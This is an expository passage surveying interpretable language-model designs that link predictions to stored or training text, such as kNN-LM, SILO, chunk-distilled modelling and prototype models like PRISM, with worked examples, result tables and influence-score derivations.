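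*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that bases each prediction on one of three kinds of match: an exact match in a reference corpus, an exact match in the prompt, or a fuzzy match in the prompt, for which a neural network measures similarity. The published version improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over earlier interpretable models and came much closer to black-box language models. Users can trace every prediction to matched passages, but two of the three kinds of match are with the prompt, and these can explain why the model predicted a word without giving any information about its training data.

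Ordinary transformers seem to make a similar calculation. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses a transformer's induction head mathematically and finds that it resembles a classical way of smoothing n-gram models, which blends the counts from longer and shorter matches. The main difference is that the transformer's blending weights depend on the context instead of being fixed. Kim and colleagues' hand-built head can therefore be seen as a readable counterpart to something dense models already do.

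### Inserting whole phrases

Chunk-distilled language modelling makes a yes-or-no choice about using stored text instead of gradually mixing probabilities. Li, Livescu and Zhou (2025), in *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling*, store phrases, or chunks, each with the vector of the context before it. For example, the chunk "is 42" follows "The answer to life, the universe, and everything". At each step, the program considers only chunks that followed the token just written, here "everything", and selects the one whose stored context is most similar to the current one. If the similarity passes a threshold, the program adds the whole chunk to the output. Otherwise, the base model generates one token as usual. Each accepted chunk can therefore be traced to a stored entry, but the tokens from the base model cannot.

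Whether an entry can be traced to training text depends on where the chunks came from. In one set of experiments, a teacher model with 1.5 billion parameters processed a training corpus and marked the phrases to which it assigned high probability. With these chunks, the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-103 fell from 34.83 to 22.90, compared with 32.19 for kNN-LM. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the stored text, because the teacher, which had a perplexity of 14.48 by itself, contributed its own knowledge by choosing the phrases. In other experiments, the chunks came from the model's own earlier answers, so tracing one would lead to a previous output instead of a training document.

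*Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (2022) presents NPM, a model that fills a blank in a sentence with a phrase from a reference corpus. Its encoder turns the blank into two vectors, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for the end, and searches the corpus for the nearest match to each. This avoids storing a separate vector for every possible phrase. The encoder is trained on sentences with a phrase hidden, such as "the Seattle Seahawks". Users can trace the words of every answer to the corpus, but they can't trace why the encoder selected them. Developers can replace the corpus without retraining the encoder, and the answers then come from text that wasn't used in training.

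### Keeping some text out of the parameters

*SILO Language Models* (2023) deliberately separates stored text from training text. SILO's developers trained its parameters only on text with little legal risk, such as permissively licensed documents. They put riskier text only in a datastore, which the model searches in the same way as kNN-LM. A document that exists only in the datastore affects predictions only through the votes of its entries, so its owner can have it removed by asking for those entries to be deleted. This prevents the same sentence from affecting a prediction through both the parameters and the datastore, but the part of the prediction that comes from the training text remains as hard to trace as before.

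Liu and colleagues reproduce some of SILO's results and compare them with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on unrestricted text. The figures below are validation perplexities for a SILO model with 1.3 billion parameters. The "text in the prompt" variant places the retrieved text in the prompt instead of mixing probabilities.

| Test text | SILO alone | With kNN-LM | With text in the prompt | Pythia alone |
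|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.93 | 14.10 | 18.90 | 9.00 |
| Enron emails | 14.66 | 6.70 | 10.80 | 7.58 |

The datastore closed about half the gap between SILO and Pythia on Wikipedia and made SILO better than Pythia on the emails. These datastores held at most 1.2 billion tokens, and the SILO researchers found that larger ones helped more. Khandelwal and colleagues, using only Wikipedia text, got better predictions by keeping most of the text out of the model's parameters. A model that trained on 100 million tokens and searched a datastore of about 3 billion reached a test perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion (lower is better).

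The variant with text in the prompt works like retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way to connect a chatbot to a collection of documents. These documents, such as a company's records or this morning's news, are often new to the model. They help readers check a claim by showing what information the model had when it answered, but they are not evidence about its training. Even when the documents come from the training set, their effect passes through every layer of a dense model, so nobody can calculate a share for each document as in the Paris example.

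SILO falls between the two cases. It never uses its riskier text to set parameters, so that text isn't strictly training data, but each stored passage contributes a definite part of the probability.

### Replacing the last step of a classifier

Classifiers, which choose between a few labels, can make their final decision entirely from stored examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fine-tuned language models for a task, removed the last layer and passed the hidden states to one of three simple rules. A nearest-neighbour rule takes the majority label of the most similar training examples. A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to sort the input into a group of training examples, then takes that group's majority label. L-means divides the training examples into two or three clusters and gives the input the label of the nearest cluster.

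Su and colleagues tested these rules with three language models on two tasks: detecting toxic statements, with 9,900 labelled examples, and judging how one sentence relates logically to another, with about 569,000 pairs. The nearest-neighbour rule changed accuracy by less than 1% in every case, and sometimes improved it. Decision trees were less reliable on the toxicity task, where they missed noticeably more toxic statements with two of the three models.

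Su and colleagues also tested attribution. For each test input, they looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change the decision, removed the set and checked the result. With the nearest-neighbour rule, they succeeded for every input. The typical set had 211 examples on the toxicity task and about 78 on the sentence pairs. A rival method based on influence functions succeeded for 27% of the toxicity inputs and 0.4% of the sentence pairs, though it was designed for tasks with two labels and the sentence task has three. L-means also succeeded every time, but the typical set for toxicity had 6,377 examples, more than 90% of the training data.

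The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because a nearest-neighbour decision must change once enough examples with the winning label are removed. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the removals affected only the last step. The language model had learned its hidden states from all the training examples, including those later removed, and it stayed the same throughout. The test therefore confirms which examples decided the vote, but not what the classifier would have done if it had never trained on them.

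Su and colleagues point out another risk when developers shorten the list of examples shown to users. If 20 neighbours vote on a label and the user sees only the closest three, those three may support the losing label. Showing the closest neighbours that agree with the decision avoids this contradiction but hides the disagreement.

### How the encoder decides what counts as near

The same limit applies to kNN-LM, chunk-distilled modelling and NPM, because each relies on a dense encoder that learned from its whole training set, as in the wren example. For kNN-LM, Khandelwal and colleagues took the vectors from a point inside the last transformer layer because this gave the lowest validation perplexity, 16.06. Vectors from the layer's output gave 17.07, and those from other points in the layer gave 16.76 to 17.14. Different vectors can produce different neighbours, so a choice made for accuracy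 can also change which authors appear as sources.

In kNN-LM, the votes identify which stored examples raised a token's probability in the finished model, whatever the encoder learned. They don't establish how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without a passage, because retraining would also change the encoder, the other stored vectors and the base model's share of the mixture. Infini-gram avoids this problem in its own part of the mixture because it matches exact word sequences, which anyone can check, but like OLMoTrace it misses paraphrases.

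### Better perplexity without better writing

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from perplexity on human-written text. Liu and colleagues warn that adding Infini-gram may not help with open-ended writing and may even harm it, because the method sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token and the text then drifts off topic. In a perplexity test, such a mistake affects only one prediction, since the context always comes from the human text, but when the model generates its own text, the wrong token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Researchers have also found that kNN-LM's perplexity gains carry over poorly to open-ended writing.

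*kNNProxy* (2026), which adapts kNN-LM to detect machine-written text, summarises two further findings from later studies. The datastore helps most with tasks that depend on memory and recurring patterns, and less with multi-step reasoning that combines facts in new ways. It also improves predictions mainly for common tokens and helps little with rare ones. The second finding seems to contradict Khandelwal and colleagues, who thought the method was most useful for rare patterns. Both could be true, since their examples include common words in unusual contexts, such as "development" after a passage about Joseph Warbrick. Khandelwal and colleagues picked those examples from cases where the datastore did much better than the base model, so they don't show how the method usually performs.

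Chunk-distilled modelling partly addresses the problem with writing, because inserting a whole phrase avoids mixing probabilities at every token. Li and colleagues measured the similarity between generated and human text with MAUVE, which ranges from 0 to 1. Their method raised the MAUVE score from 0.016 to 0.032 on WikiText-103 and from 0.024 to 0.053 on computer code. Both scores remain very low, partly because the models always chose the most likely token, and some of the improvement again comes from the teacher's choice of phrases. The weakness in reasoning also limits attribution, because if the datastore contributes little to an answer, most of that answer comes from the dense part of the model, where its sources cannot be traced.

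## Training a language model on learned prototypes

A prototype model compares each context with a set of learned vectors, each of which represents a group of similar training contexts. The largest PRISM model has about 16,000 of these vectors, far fewer than the 103 million entries in the kNN-LM datastore for WikiText-103. Training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the network. Because a learned vector has no document attached to it, developers need a way to link it back to the training text.

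### Real examples or cluster centres

Training can either require each prototype to equal the internal vector of a real training example or let it settle in the middle of a group of examples, at a point that may not match any of them exactly. Suppose the group consists of "The wren built a", "A stork made its" and "The robin was building a". With the first method, the prototype might be the vector for "The wren built a", and a user can read exactly what the model compares new contexts with. With the second, the prototype lies somewhere among the three examples, so the user sees a list of its nearest neighbours instead, but the model doesn't use these neighbours in its calculation.

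Chen and colleagues train the bird classifier ProtoPNet in three stages. They first adjust the network and its prototypes using two extra loss terms. One is low when every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the other is low when each image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. They then move each prototype onto a real training patch, a step called projection. Finally, they hold everything else fixed and readjust the weights that connect prototypes to species.

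Projection could reduce accuracy because it moves vectors that training has just optimised. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the correct species' logit can fall, provided that projection moves each prototype only a short distance compared with its distance from the image's patches. An earlier prototype network used a decoder, a second network that turned prototypes back into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from natural images. A projected prototype needs no decoder because it can be shown as the training patch it was moved to.

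### Prototypes in text classifiers

Ming, Xu and colleagues soon applied the idea to text in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019). Their model, ProSeNet, turns a whole sequence into one vector. Every four passes through the training data, training moves each prototype onto the nearest training sequence. In one example, the model classifies the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative because of two prototypes. "Good food but worst service" has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 towards a negative label, so it contributes 1.45. "Service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it contributes 0.33. Ming and colleagues also penalised prototypes that were too close together, because training with many prototypes often produced near-duplicates.

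Longer reviews are harder to match to a prototype, since one review may praise the food, complain about the waiter and then discuss the price. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) therefore introduced ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence to its most similar prototype and passes the matches, in order, to a recurrent network. On average, its accuracy came within 1.9 percentage points of a black-box model's. ProtoryNet started with 200 prototypes, but many were unnecessary. On Amazon reviews, 92 of them never matched a validation sentence, while one matched more than 40% of all sentences, so matching it reveals little about any particular sentence. Removing the rarely used prototypes left between 7 and 23, depending on the dataset, which is few enough to read easily.

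ProtoTEx, a propaganda detector for news sentences, uses cluster centres as prototypes. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) gave it 20, including one for all the sentences without propaganda, which have little else in common. After training, they rank the training sentences by distance from each prototype and show users the nearest ones. ProtoTEx matched BART-large, the language model it was built on, with a macro F1 (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.75. Its training alternates between two extra losses. One moves each prototype close to at least one training sentence, and the other moves each training sentence close to at least one prototype. PRISM's clustering losses have the same two-way form.

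In *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), each prototype is explained by the text of the nearest training example with the same label. These nearest examples were most varied when training pulled only one prototype towards each example. Pulling more prototypes towards each example raised accuracy slightly but left many prototypes with the same explanation. The network could classify well without distinct prototypes, so a developer who wants them has to make the training objective favor them.

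### Why a text generator needs a different output

In most of these classifiers, every prototype has one weight for each label. The table of weights is small when the labels are "positive" and "negative", and still manageable for 200 bird species. For a language model, the labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary. The largest PRISM model that Ley and colleagues trained has 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,259 tokens, so a full table would contain about 823 million weights. The backbone has about 1.56 billion parameters, so the table would make the model more than 50% larger. It would also be about ten times the size of the ordinary output head.

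PRISM avoids the table by giving its prototypes the same form as the hidden state. Each prototype in this model is a list of 1,600 numbers, so together they need only about 26 million parameters. The existing output head can turn a prototype into scores for every token, just as it does with a hidden state.

Ley and colleagues also dropped projection. They argue that a prototype should represent a group of contexts rather than copy one, because a training context has only one observed next token but could usually be followed by others. This is a reasonable view of what a prototype should mean, but it doesn't show that projection would fail. A prototype moved onto the hidden state of "The wren built a" would still produce scores for the whole vocabulary through the output head. Ley and colleagues leave projection to future work, and without it no PRISM prototype can be identified with one training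 passage.

### How PRISM makes a prediction

PRISM leaves the backbone unchanged and adds a series of steps between the hidden state z and the logits. It first calculates the cosine similarity between z and each prototype pᵢ:

cᵢ = (z · pᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖pᵢ‖)

This number is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model then applies a ReLU, which changes negative values to zero, and keeps only the k largest results as the activations aᵢ. All other prototypes have an activation of zero. With k = 16 and 1,024 prototypes, at least 1,008 of them do not affect a given prediction.

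Next, the model multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results to get an approximation of the hidden state, ẑ. The residual r is whatever the approximation misses:

ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ  and  r = z − ẑ

Because the output head W only multiplies and adds, it can process each part separately, and the logits divide in the same way:

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ

Wpᵢ is a fixed list of scores, one for each token, which Ley and colleagues call the prototype's logit signature. The context determines only which signatures enter the sum and how strongly. A prototype can also lower a token's logit, because its score for that token can be negative but its activation can't.

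Suppose the hidden state is z = (3, 1) and the only prototype is p = (3, 0). The vocabulary contains only "nest" and "house", whose rows in the output head are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity between z and p is 9 / (3.162 × 3) = 0.949.

| Part | Vector | Logit of "nest" | Logit of "house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.949 × (3, 0) = (2.846, 0) | 2.846 | 0 |
| Residual | (3, 1) − (2.846, 0) = (0.154, 1) | 0.154 | 1 |
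| Total | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The probability of "nest" is 0.88, and the prototype supplies 95% of its logit. The residual supplies the other 5% but lowers the probability of "nest", because probabilities depend on the differences between logits and the residual adds more to "house" than to "nest". If the residual were zero, the probability of "nest" would rise to 0.95, and if the prototype's contribution were zero, it would fall to 0.30. A user therefore needs to see how each part affects the competing tokens as well as the chosen one.

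A prototype's direction determines when the model selects it, and its length helps determine how much it adds to a logit. If p in the example were (1, 0), its cosine similarity with z would still be 0.949, but it would add only 0.949 to the logit of "nest" and leave 2.051 to the residual.

### What the four losses prevent

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_CE + λ_REC · L_REC + λ_R1 · L_R1 + λ_R2 · L_R2

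L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which keeps the model's predictions accurate. It also prevents the backbone from giving every context the same hidden state. The prototypes could match that single state perfectly, making the other three losses very low, but the model could not distinguish between contexts.

Cross-entropy alone can't train the prototypes, so the other three losses have to. The residual is defined as what remains of Wz after subtracting the prototypes' contributions, so the total is Wz regardless of the prototypes. An exact split of the logits therefore proves little.

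L_REC, the reconstruction loss, is the average squared length of the residual. It prevents the model from leaving most of the hidden state to the residual, which would make the list of prototypes nearly irrelevant. In the example above, the loss is 0.154² + 1² = 1.02. Lengthening the prototype to (3.162, 0) would reduce the loss only to 1, but turning the prototype to (3, 1) would reduce the loss to zero.

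A low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that prototypes resemble real contexts. Suppose the only hidden states in the training data are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Two prototypes at (3.162, 0) and (0, 3.162) can reproduce both exactly when both prototypes are active, although neither points in the same direction as a context. The prototypes would form a useful set of building blocks, called a sparse dictionary, but a user who asked what text one represented would find only partial matches. The mismatch is mild here, since each prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.949 with one of the contexts. TinyStories hidden states have 768 numbers instead of two, which leaves much more room for directions that resemble no real context.

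L_R1 addresses this by finding the most similar token position in the batch for each prototype and rewarding greater similarity between the two. In the example, it would turn one prototype towards (3, 1) and the other towards (1, 3). L_R2 finds the most similar prototype for each token position and again rewards greater similarity. Without L_R2, every prototype could be close to some real context while most contexts were far from all the prototypes.

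Both clustering losses use the activations that remain after top-k selection, so a prototype gets no gradient from them in a batch where it isn't selected at any position. PRISM also has no equivalent of ProtoPNet's separation cost, which requires labels to determine which prototypes a training example should be far from.

### A prediction in a simple story

Ley and colleagues examined the design on TinyStories, a dataset of short stories in simple language, with a backbone of 124 million parameters. One prompt is about a boy called Timmy, who learns that broken things "can be fixed with a little". The model gives high probability to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" as the next word. The paper describes four of the 16 active prototypes.

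| Prototype | Pattern it appears to represent | Words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Set phrases | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Abstract ways to repair something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Support from other people | help, love, patience |

The breakdown shows that the model predicts equally fitting words for different reasons. "Bit" gets most of its support from P605, because "a little bit" is a common phrase, and would get it even if nothing in the story were broken. "Help" combines support from P76 and P497. The training contexts near P884 mention care, love, effort and creativity, so a reader can see what kind of text the prototype represents.

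A dense model might give the same five words similar probabilities, but it would not divide them in this way. The paper's chart combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in a single column, so the four named prototypes show only part of the calculation. The neighbouring contexts are examples of when a prototype is active, and the chart doesn't measure how much each contributed to training it. Ley and colleagues use separate influence scores for that.

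### What clustering and the number of prototypes change

Ley and colleagues trained a series of TinyStories models, changing one setting at a time to find out which choices matter. The standard model has 1,024 prototypes (K), keeps 16 active (k), and weights L_R1 by 0.25 and L_R2 by 0.05. They measured three main things besides cross-entropy.

Coverage is the average similarity between each prototype and its closest context in a large sample of validation text. The weighted rank measures how specific the active prototypes are. It is the average position of the true next token in the active prototypes' signatures, with more weight given to prototypes that contribute more to that token. A rank near 1 would mean that the main prototypes strongly favour the true token. The researchers also removed either the residual or the prototypes from the finished model and measured how much the cross-entropy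 rose.

| Setting | Cross-entropy | Coverage | Weighted rank | Rise without residual | Rise without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 | 0.636 | 8.076 |
| No clustering | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 | 0.610 | 7.921 |
| Mild clustering | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 | 0.610 | 8.085 |
| Strong clustering | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 | 0.726 | 7.970 |
| k = 8 | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 5.3 | 0.951 | 7.565 |
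| k = 64 | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 43.1 | 0.196 | 8.935 |
| K = 512 | 1.2491 | 0.994 | 12.1 | 0.645 | 7.944 |
| K = 4,096 | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 8.1 | 0.569 | 8.412 |

Clustering had the clearest effect. Compared with no clustering, the standard setting raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.987, while perplexity rose by less than 1%, from 3.47 to 3.49. Mild clustering, with the weight of L_R1 reduced to 0.1, achieved almost the same coverage with a better weighted rank, and raised perplexity even less. Strong clustering added little further coverage and raised perplexity by 3% compared with no clustering. The paper gives one result per setting, so differences of a few thousandths in cross-entropy could be due to chance, but the increase in coverage is far too large to be explained that way.

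For example, in a sentence about making a "big, yummy cake", the main prototype in the model without clustering has a signature that favours "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the main prototype favours "cake", "pastry" and "dessert", and the weighted rank falls from 198 to 6. The model without clustering gives a worse explanation, but it can still predict "cake" well because many loosely related signatures can add up to the right answer.

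Coverage is a limited measure of grounding because a prototype needs only one close context to score well, and that context may come from the validation text, which the model never trained on. High coverage therefore shows that prototypes lie close to real text, but not that each one represents a coherent group or that particular training passages produced it.

The removal tests measure how much of the prediction passes through the prototypes. Removing the prototypes raises the standard model's cross-entropy from 1.25 to about 9.3, a perplexity of more than 11,000, while removing the residual raises it to 1.89, a perplexity of 6.6. These figures support Ley and colleagues' conclusion that most of the prediction passes through the prototypes. The residual still matters, though, since removing it nearly doubles the perplexity.

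The removal results do not show whether the prototypes represent training examples. In the model without clustering, removing the prototypes raised cross-entropy by 7.92, almost the same as in the standard model, although its prototypes were far from any real context. The prediction depends on the prototypes in both models because the reconstruction loss makes them account for most of the hidden state. The evidence that the prototypes resemble real text is their coverage, which has to be judged separately from the removal results.

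A smaller k, meaning fewer active prototypes, makes the explanation more specific but less complete. With eight active prototypes, the weighted rank is 5.3, the best in the series, but removing the residual multiplies perplexity by about 2.6. With 64, removing the residual multiplies it by only 1.2, so the prototypes explain nearly everything, but a reader has to consider all 64 and each is less specific. In a sentence about a very big dragon, the main prototype favours "dragon", "knight" and "king" at k = 8, but "story", "bird" and "and" at k = 16.

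Using more prototypes can also make each one more specific. Increasing K from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered the weighted rank from 15.4 to 8.1 with almost no increase in cross-entropy. In the dragon sentence, the main prototype then favoured "prince", "knight" and "queen", which was an improvement on "story" and "bird" but less precise than the one at k = 8. But coverage fell to 0.823. Because coverage is an average, this could mean that all the prototypes are slightly further from real text or that a minority match nothing at all, and a developer would want to know which before showing their neighbours to users. Adding prototypes also didn't always improve the weighted rank, since the model with 512 had a better one than the model with 1,024.

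### Training with prototypes or adding them later

Training a large language model takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient to add prototypes to an existing one. Ley and colleagues tried this with a dense TinyStories model of the same size. They kept its backbone fixed and trained a new output head and 1,024 prototypes. In some runs, they also trained a small adapter to adjust the final hidden state. The table compares these runs with PRISM trained from scratch. The prototype share is the fraction of the positive support for the true token's logit that comes from prototypes. The last column is the average similarity between a context and its closest prototype.

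| Model | Cross-entropy | Prototype share | Coverage | Context to closest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, new head and prototypes | 1.227 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.271 |
| The same with an adapter | 1.248 | 0.671 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| With an adapter and only L_R1 for clustering | 1.249 | 0.722 | 0.473 | 0.264 |
| PRISM from scratch | 1.251 | 0.941 | 0.987 | 0.869 |

The dense model kept its accuracy, and prototypes supplied about 70% of the positive support for the true token. But the best coverage was only 0.473, and most contexts were far from every prototype. Clustering losses made little difference here. With the new head and no adapter, they raised coverage only from 0.338 to 0.358, whereas they raised it from 0.179 to 0.987 when the model was trained from scratch.

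The likely reason is that a trainable backbone learns to place similar contexts close together around the prototypes, while the prototypes move towards the contexts. With a fixed backbone, only the prototypes can move, and the dense model's hidden states may not form compact groups for them to represent. The comparison therefore shows that good prototypes are hard to fit to an unchanged dense model, but not how well they would fit if developers continued to train the whole network. That would take more computation than fitting a new output, but perhaps much less than starting again.

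Ley and colleagues found other signs that clustering changes the backbone. They compared pairs of tokens in a PRISM model and in a control model trained without the clustering losses. In PRISM, 26.8% of pairs shared no active prototype, compared with 6.6% in the control. Pairs with similar final hidden states were about 36.5% more likely than random pairs to share a prototype in PRISM, but less than 1% more likely in the control.

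The figure of 26.8% is an improvement but still low. If each token used 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random, about 78% of pairs would have none in common. Some prototypes must therefore be active in a large share of contexts, like the ProtoryNet prototype that matched 40% of sentences. Such prototypes may help prediction, for example by supporting words that can appear almost anywhere, but they do little to narrow down which training text is relevant.

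Clustering also affects earlier layers. At layer 10 of 12, the similarity of two hidden states in PRISM already predicted whether the tokens would share a prototype, with a score of 0.718 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.939 at the final hidden state. The dense model's scores rose from 0.296 to 0.597 over the same layers, but this comparison favours PRISM because both models are scored on PRISM's own groups. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features, give a fairer measure of organisation. Replacing PRISM's final hidden states with rebuilt ones raised cross-entropy by 0.262, compared with 0.332 for the control and 0.470 for the dense model. PRISM's hidden states are apparently easier to describe with a few features, even when those features are not its own prototypes.

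Training from scratch therefore seems to give PRISM much of its advantage over an explanation added later, but it also makes "similar" harder to interpret. The losses train the backbone to bring contexts and prototypes together, so high coverage is partly a result of that training. The closeness is real within the model and affects which prototypes become active, but a person might not group the same contexts together, as the ProtoPNets that relied on compression artefacts showed.

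### Prototypes that are internal channels

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" in a different sense. Its prototypes replace self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position collect information from earlier ones. Each layer of the model has 32 prototypes, which are learned vectors, and each one controls a channel that carries information forward through the text.

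A write gate compares each token's vector with the 32 prototypes and uses a softmax to divide the token's information among the channels. Each channel keeps a running average of what it receives, in which older tokens count for less. If a channel's decay factor is 0.9, a token's contribution halves after about 6.6 more tokens. To retrieve information for a later token, a read gate compares that token with the same prototypes and sets how much to take from each channel. Updating a running average takes the same amount of computation at every step, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with self-attention it grows with the square of the length.

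The channels often specialise. Yordanov and colleagues found one in layer 9 that responded to words about women and girls, and another that partly responded to words about men. When they disrupted the first, the probability of "women" in their test sentences fell by up to 16.6%, but by only 3.1% on average. Disrupting the second raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%. These tests are good evidence that the channels affect what the model writes. However, the model is less accurate than a similar transformer with ordinary attention. In the largest experiment, its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the transformer.

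The tests don't connect a channel to training examples. The model has no counterpart to PRISM's clustering losses, so its training doesn't reward a prototype for staying close to any real context. A developer can search for texts that strongly activate a channel, as Yordanov and colleagues did with validation text, but the same search works for almost any part of a dense model. A channel's output also passes through more layers before it reaches the output head, so a developer can't read its contribution directly from the logits as they can in PRISM. The Prototype Transformer can help a developer see what kind of information a model is using and change its behaviour, but it has no built-in way to trace a prediction to the training text it came from.

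Language models wrote the labels for both kinds of prototype, and people find such labels easy to believe. Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the ten sequences that activated each channel most and name their main theme. The channels scored 6.5 out of 10 on average for having a clearly separate theme, compared with 5.9 for the best features that a sparse autoencoder found in the ordinary transformer. This difference is small given how much the scores varied. Yordanov and colleagues warn that some channels mix several themes and that the labels are approximations. PRISM's labels need the same caution. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them from each prototype's highest-scoring tokens and nearest contexts, so a label such as "practical action" may describe those few examples better than it describes everything the prototype does.

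## Retrieving and ranking training examples in a prototype model

A PRISM prototype is a list of numbers, so finding training passages for it takes a separate step. The simplest way is to run the trained model over the training text, record which prototypes are active at each position, and save the contexts in which each prototype is most active. When a user asks about a prediction, the developer shows the saved contexts for the prototypes that were active at the position of that prediction.

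In a PRISM model trained on web text, Ley and colleagues found a prototype that was highly active after "The Riverwalk in San". The top tokens in its logit signature are "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", so a user can quickly see that it completes place names. The saved contexts are less useful for explaining a particular word, because the lookup compares only the contexts and ignores the word that came next in the training text. A user who asks why the model wrote "San Francisco" could get the Riverwalk sentence. The Riverwalk is in San Antonio, so that sentence, if anything, trained the model to make "Francisco" less likely.

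### Influence through the active prototypes

For a finer ranking, Ley and colleagues use the influence score, g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train, but calculate it only over the prototypes, holding the rest of the model fixed. With 4,096 prototypes of 768 numbers each, each gradient has about 3.1 million entries, while a gradient over the backbone would have about 124 million.

The first step is to find the gradient for the query, which is the predicted token that the user wants to explain. Each active prototype enters the hidden state multiplied by its activation aᵢ, so moving it changes the prediction in proportion to aᵢ. The gradient for prototype i is

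gᵢ = aᵢ (w̄ − w_y)

where w_y is the output head's row for the query token and w̄ is the average of all the rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities. An inactive prototype has a gradient of zero. The second step multiplies this gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives the query direction, u.

The third step finds the gradient for each training position, meaning one token of the training text and the context before it. This gradient has the same form but uses the activations and next token at that position, along with probabilities calculated from the prototypes alone. It also includes the position's share of the two clustering losses. The score is the sum of uᵢ · gᵢ over the prototypes that were active at the training position.

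Suppose there are three prototypes and two tokens, "nest" and "house", with output rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query is "nest" after "The wren built a". Prototypes 1 and 2 are active at 0.9 and 0.5, and the model gives "nest" a probability of 0.7. The bracket in the formula is (0.7, 0.3) − (1, 0) = (−0.3, 0.3), so the query's gradient is (−0.27, 0.27) for prototype 1 and (−0.15, 0.15) for prototype 2. If the curvature is 1 for prototypes 1 and 3 and 0.5 for prototype 2, the correction doubles the gradient for prototype 2.

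The training position is "nest" after "The robin built a". Prototypes 2 and 3 have activations of 0.8 and 0.4 there, and the prototypes alone give "nest" a probability of 0.6. The table leaves out the clustering terms.

| Prototype | Query direction | Training gradient | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.27, 0.27) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.30, 0.30) | (−0.32, 0.32) | 0.192 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (−0.16, 0.16) | 0 |

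Only prototype 2 contributes, because it is the only one in both the query direction and the training position. The positive score means that giving the robin sentence more weight would support "nest". If the sentence had continued with "house", the score would have been −0.288, but a lookup by shared prototypes would treat the two versions alike because the same prototypes are active in both.

Prototypes can also affect each other through the curvature. If the Hessian has an entry of 0.2 linking prototypes 2 and 3, the correction spreads the query direction to prototype 3, because moving one prototype can partly offset moving the other. Prototype 2 then contributes 0.209 and prototype 3 contributes −0.021, for a total of 0.188. The training position still contributes only through its own active prototypes, but these can now include prototypes that the query didn't activate.

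### How clustering simplifies the curvature

If the links between prototypes are weak, a program can correct each prototype's gradient separately, which takes very little computation. Two theorems in the PRISM paper describe when this is reasonable. Theorem 4.1 gives the curvature of the reconstruction and clustering losses:

H = η G_A ⊗ I + diag(B₁, …, B_K),  with G_A = Σ_t a_t a_tᵀ

Here a_t is the list of activations at training position t, and η is a constant. Each entry of the shared-use matrix G_A is the product of two prototypes' activations, summed over all training positions, so it is zero if the two are never active together. The robin sentence adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the entry for prototypes 2 and 3. The term ⊗ I applies the same entry to every coordinate of the two prototypes.

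The shared-use matrix comes from the reconstruction loss, because prototypes that are active together jointly reconstruct the hidden state. Each block B_k belongs to one prototype and comes from the clustering losses, whose terms each compare one prototype with one context. Clustering therefore increases the curvature around individual prototypes without adding links between them.

Theorem 4.2 simplifies each block to a single number, the stiffness D_k. To find it, Ley and colleagues add up the activations that the clustering losses select for the prototype, using the losses' weights, and divide by the prototype's squared length. They then rescale the shared-use matrix by the stiffnesses, which form the diagonal matrix D:

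M = η D^(−1/2) G_A D^(−1/2)  and  κ(I + M) ≤ 1 + λ_max(M)

M is called the coupling matrix. With η = 1, the entry of 0.32 stays at 0.32 if both prototypes have a stiffness of 1, but falls to 0.08 if both have 4. The rescaling turns the simplified Hessian into I + M, and the theorem limits its condition number κ to at most one plus the largest eigenvalue of M. Stronger clustering raises the stiffness, which shrinks M and brings the rescaled Hessian closer to the identity matrix, where the prototypes have no links.

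Ley and colleagues measured these matrices in TinyStories models with 124 million parameters and 4,096 prototypes. The condition number of M was 6.18 × 10⁷ without clustering and 456 with the strongest clustering. The most heavily shared 5% of prototypes accounted for 94.6% of all shared use without clustering and still accounted for 65.1% with it.

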